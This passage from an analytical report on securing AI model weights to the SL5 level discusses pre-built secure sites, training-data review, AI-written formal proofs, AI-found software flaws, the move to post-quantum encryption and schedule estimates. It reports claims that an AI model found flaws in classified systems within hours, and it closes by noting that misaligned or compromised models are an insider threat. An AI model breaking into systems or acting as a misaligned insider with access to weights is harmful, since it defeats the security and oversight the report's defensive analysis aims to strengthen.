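A lab that built an SL5 site in advance would own it before needing to run it at SL5. The accelerators in a large site can cost billions of dollars and lose value every year, so few companies would leave them idle. The lab could use the site for ordinary work until then, with the SL5 restrictions switched off. But the machines would be connected to outside networks for months or years, and an intruder could hide in their firmware, the built-in software that survives an ordinary wipe. Before switching the restrictions on, the lab would have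 to inspect or replace thousands of machines.

A lab also has to test and sign every program that runs next to the weights. According to IFP, a leading lab's codebase can reach billions of lines, far too much to review in six months. The lab would have to prepare a much smaller set of programs in advance and keep it up to date until it made the decision.

Reviewing training data is also manageable, despite its volume. RAND cites a rumour that GPT-4's training data came to more than 10 terabytes. At 5 kilobytes per document, 10 terabytes is two billion documents. If automatic checks flagged one in a thousand and a reviewer needed a minute for each, the job would take about 33,000 hours, or six months for 33 people. The draft standard also lets a lab review only a sample of the flagged documents. Reviewers would not catch attacks that the automatic checks missed.

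The best preparation is probably a rehearsal. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs. The team hopes to work out how to protect the labs' core internal operations by 2028. A lab that had moved a real model into such a site and worked there for a month would know much better whether six months is enough.

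Six months seems plausible for a small site whose vetted staff have practised the move, but optimistic for a lab's whole research operation. The government's 2015 sprint left out more than a quarter of users, and a lab that left a quarter of its weight copies outside the enclave would achieve very little. Six months would also be too short for convincing outside tests, so the lab might reach the security level without anyone having confirmed it.

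### Proofs written by AI

AI is most likely to speed up the software work. One way is formal verification, in which somebody writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every possible input, and a computer checks each step. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try.

Until recently, formal verification cost too much for almost any company. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its developers spent 20 person-years on the project and wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

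Language models make mistakes, but mistakes matter less in writing proofs than in most work. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest attempt so far. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing widely used open-source code. The proofs ran to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, although length is a poor measure of what a proof achieves.

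The seL4 proof showed that the system does what its specification requires. Many of the new proofs cover much less. A typical one shows that a test program built from a library can't crash with a memory error, a common flaw that attackers use to take over a machine. It holds only for inputs up to a fixed size, and only for programs that do one thing at a time and run on RISC-V processors, which are rare in data centres. The library could still give wrong answers or reveal a secret.

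The restriction to RISC-V may not last. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete Linux program for x86, the type of processor in most servers. Leip's firm believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

The harder limit is deciding what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company that sells this expertise, but the point is sound. A lab might prove that a program never sends out more than 140 megabytes a day but overlook a second network port that the proof doesn't cover. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about the technique but notes that formally verified systems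 can still have bugs.

An SL5 lab could avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the critical software small. If only a few thousand lines of code control what leaves the weight store, the lab doesn't need proofs about billions of lines. AI could plausibly reduce the work of proving those lines correct from years of expert time to weeks. "The weights never leave" would still be hard to write as a specification, since every answer a model gives reveals a little about its weights.

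### Finding bugs faster than people can fix them

AI has also become very good at finding software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries. Two months later, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure their software.

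By late May, Anthropic had also used the model to run its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 91 percent were real flaws and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. If the 62 percent rate holds for the rest, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

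Somebody still has to fix the flaws that AI finds, and *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that checking, disclosing and patching them have become the new bottleneck. A lab can fix its own code quickly, but it depends on volunteers and suppliers to fix much of the rest.

A thorough search for software flaws may also leave a state with enough of them to break in. Suppose a foreign intelligence service knows ten secret flaws in a lab's software, and the lab has a 90 percent chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance that it fixes all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The lab would be much harder to attack, but it would still need several independent layers of defence.

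### An earlier switch to new encryption

AI has already led Anthropic and OpenAI to bring forward their switch to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum encryption, and both companies now plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027.

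Microsoft aims to move its critical products by 2029. The labs are smaller and have fewer old systems, but the difference also suggests how much time executives can save by making the move a priority when the replacement technology already exists. This is still only a plan, and the last few systems may take longest, as they did at Google.

The switch protects only future traffic, so an attacker who has recorded a lab's encrypted transfers could still decrypt them if the old methods fail. A lab that had just bought encryption devices for an SL5 site might also have to replace them and wait for certified devices that support the new standards.

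### Stronger attackers

Attackers can use the same tools. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He cited General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency, according to an Associated Press story, Winnipeg Free Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The agency declined to comment. The summary above a Reuters story in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) overstates the evidence by attributing the words directly to Rudd.

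An unnamed official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies ran Anthropic's Mythos model against their own systems and that it found flaws within hours (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). The official did not say that the model had exploited the flaws that quickly. It is also unclear how much inside access the agencies gave it, and an outside attacker would start with less.

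More than 100 cybersecurity experts also thought people were making too much of Mythos, though they did not address Warner's claim. In a letter opposing the government's restrictions on Anthropic's models, they wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". This is hardly reassuring for a lab, because if other models can do the same work, attackers don't need Mythos.

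Even the milder version matters for SL5, which calls for protection equivalent to that of the most closely held US intelligence. If a model can find flaws within hours in systems protected that well, a lab could meet that standard and still be vulnerable.

The attackers will also improve while the lab is building. IAPS estimates that China's AI industry is seven or eight months behind the American frontier. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so China would have a comparable model around the end of 2026. A 51-month programme is more than six times as long as that gap, so the lab has to plan for attackers with better models than any its own security team can use today.

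Physical limits, such as a slow cable, should last longer than software defences as AI improves. A better model may find a way through a complicated program that looked secure in 2026, but it can't send more data through a cable than the cable can carry. Attackers may still learn to get more value from less data.

### Steps that AI leaves alone

If AI halved the time needed for the inventory, the SL3 work, the requirements and the installation, the chips would arrive in month 36 and installation would end in month 39. Testing would then end in month 45 instead of month 51.

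AI could save more time by shortening the work on the chip. Keles mentions Harmonic, whose AI already verifies hardware designs. Finding a mistake before the design goes to the factory can save the time needed to make a corrected version. If AI also reduced the chip step from 33 months to 24, the lab would finish in month 42. The finish date would then depend on construction of the site, and a language model can't do that physical work.

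AI can fill in an application for a clearance or certificate, but an official still has to approve it. It can monitor for unusual behaviour around the clock, but needs months of records to learn what is usual. It also can't make a chief executive give up the revenue from selling the lab's best model.

AI could reduce the number of people a lab has to vet by doing work that now requires researchers to have access to the weights. But the AI agents would then have that access. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats misaligned or compromised models as a distinct kind of insider threat, but its first draft contains no measures specific to them.
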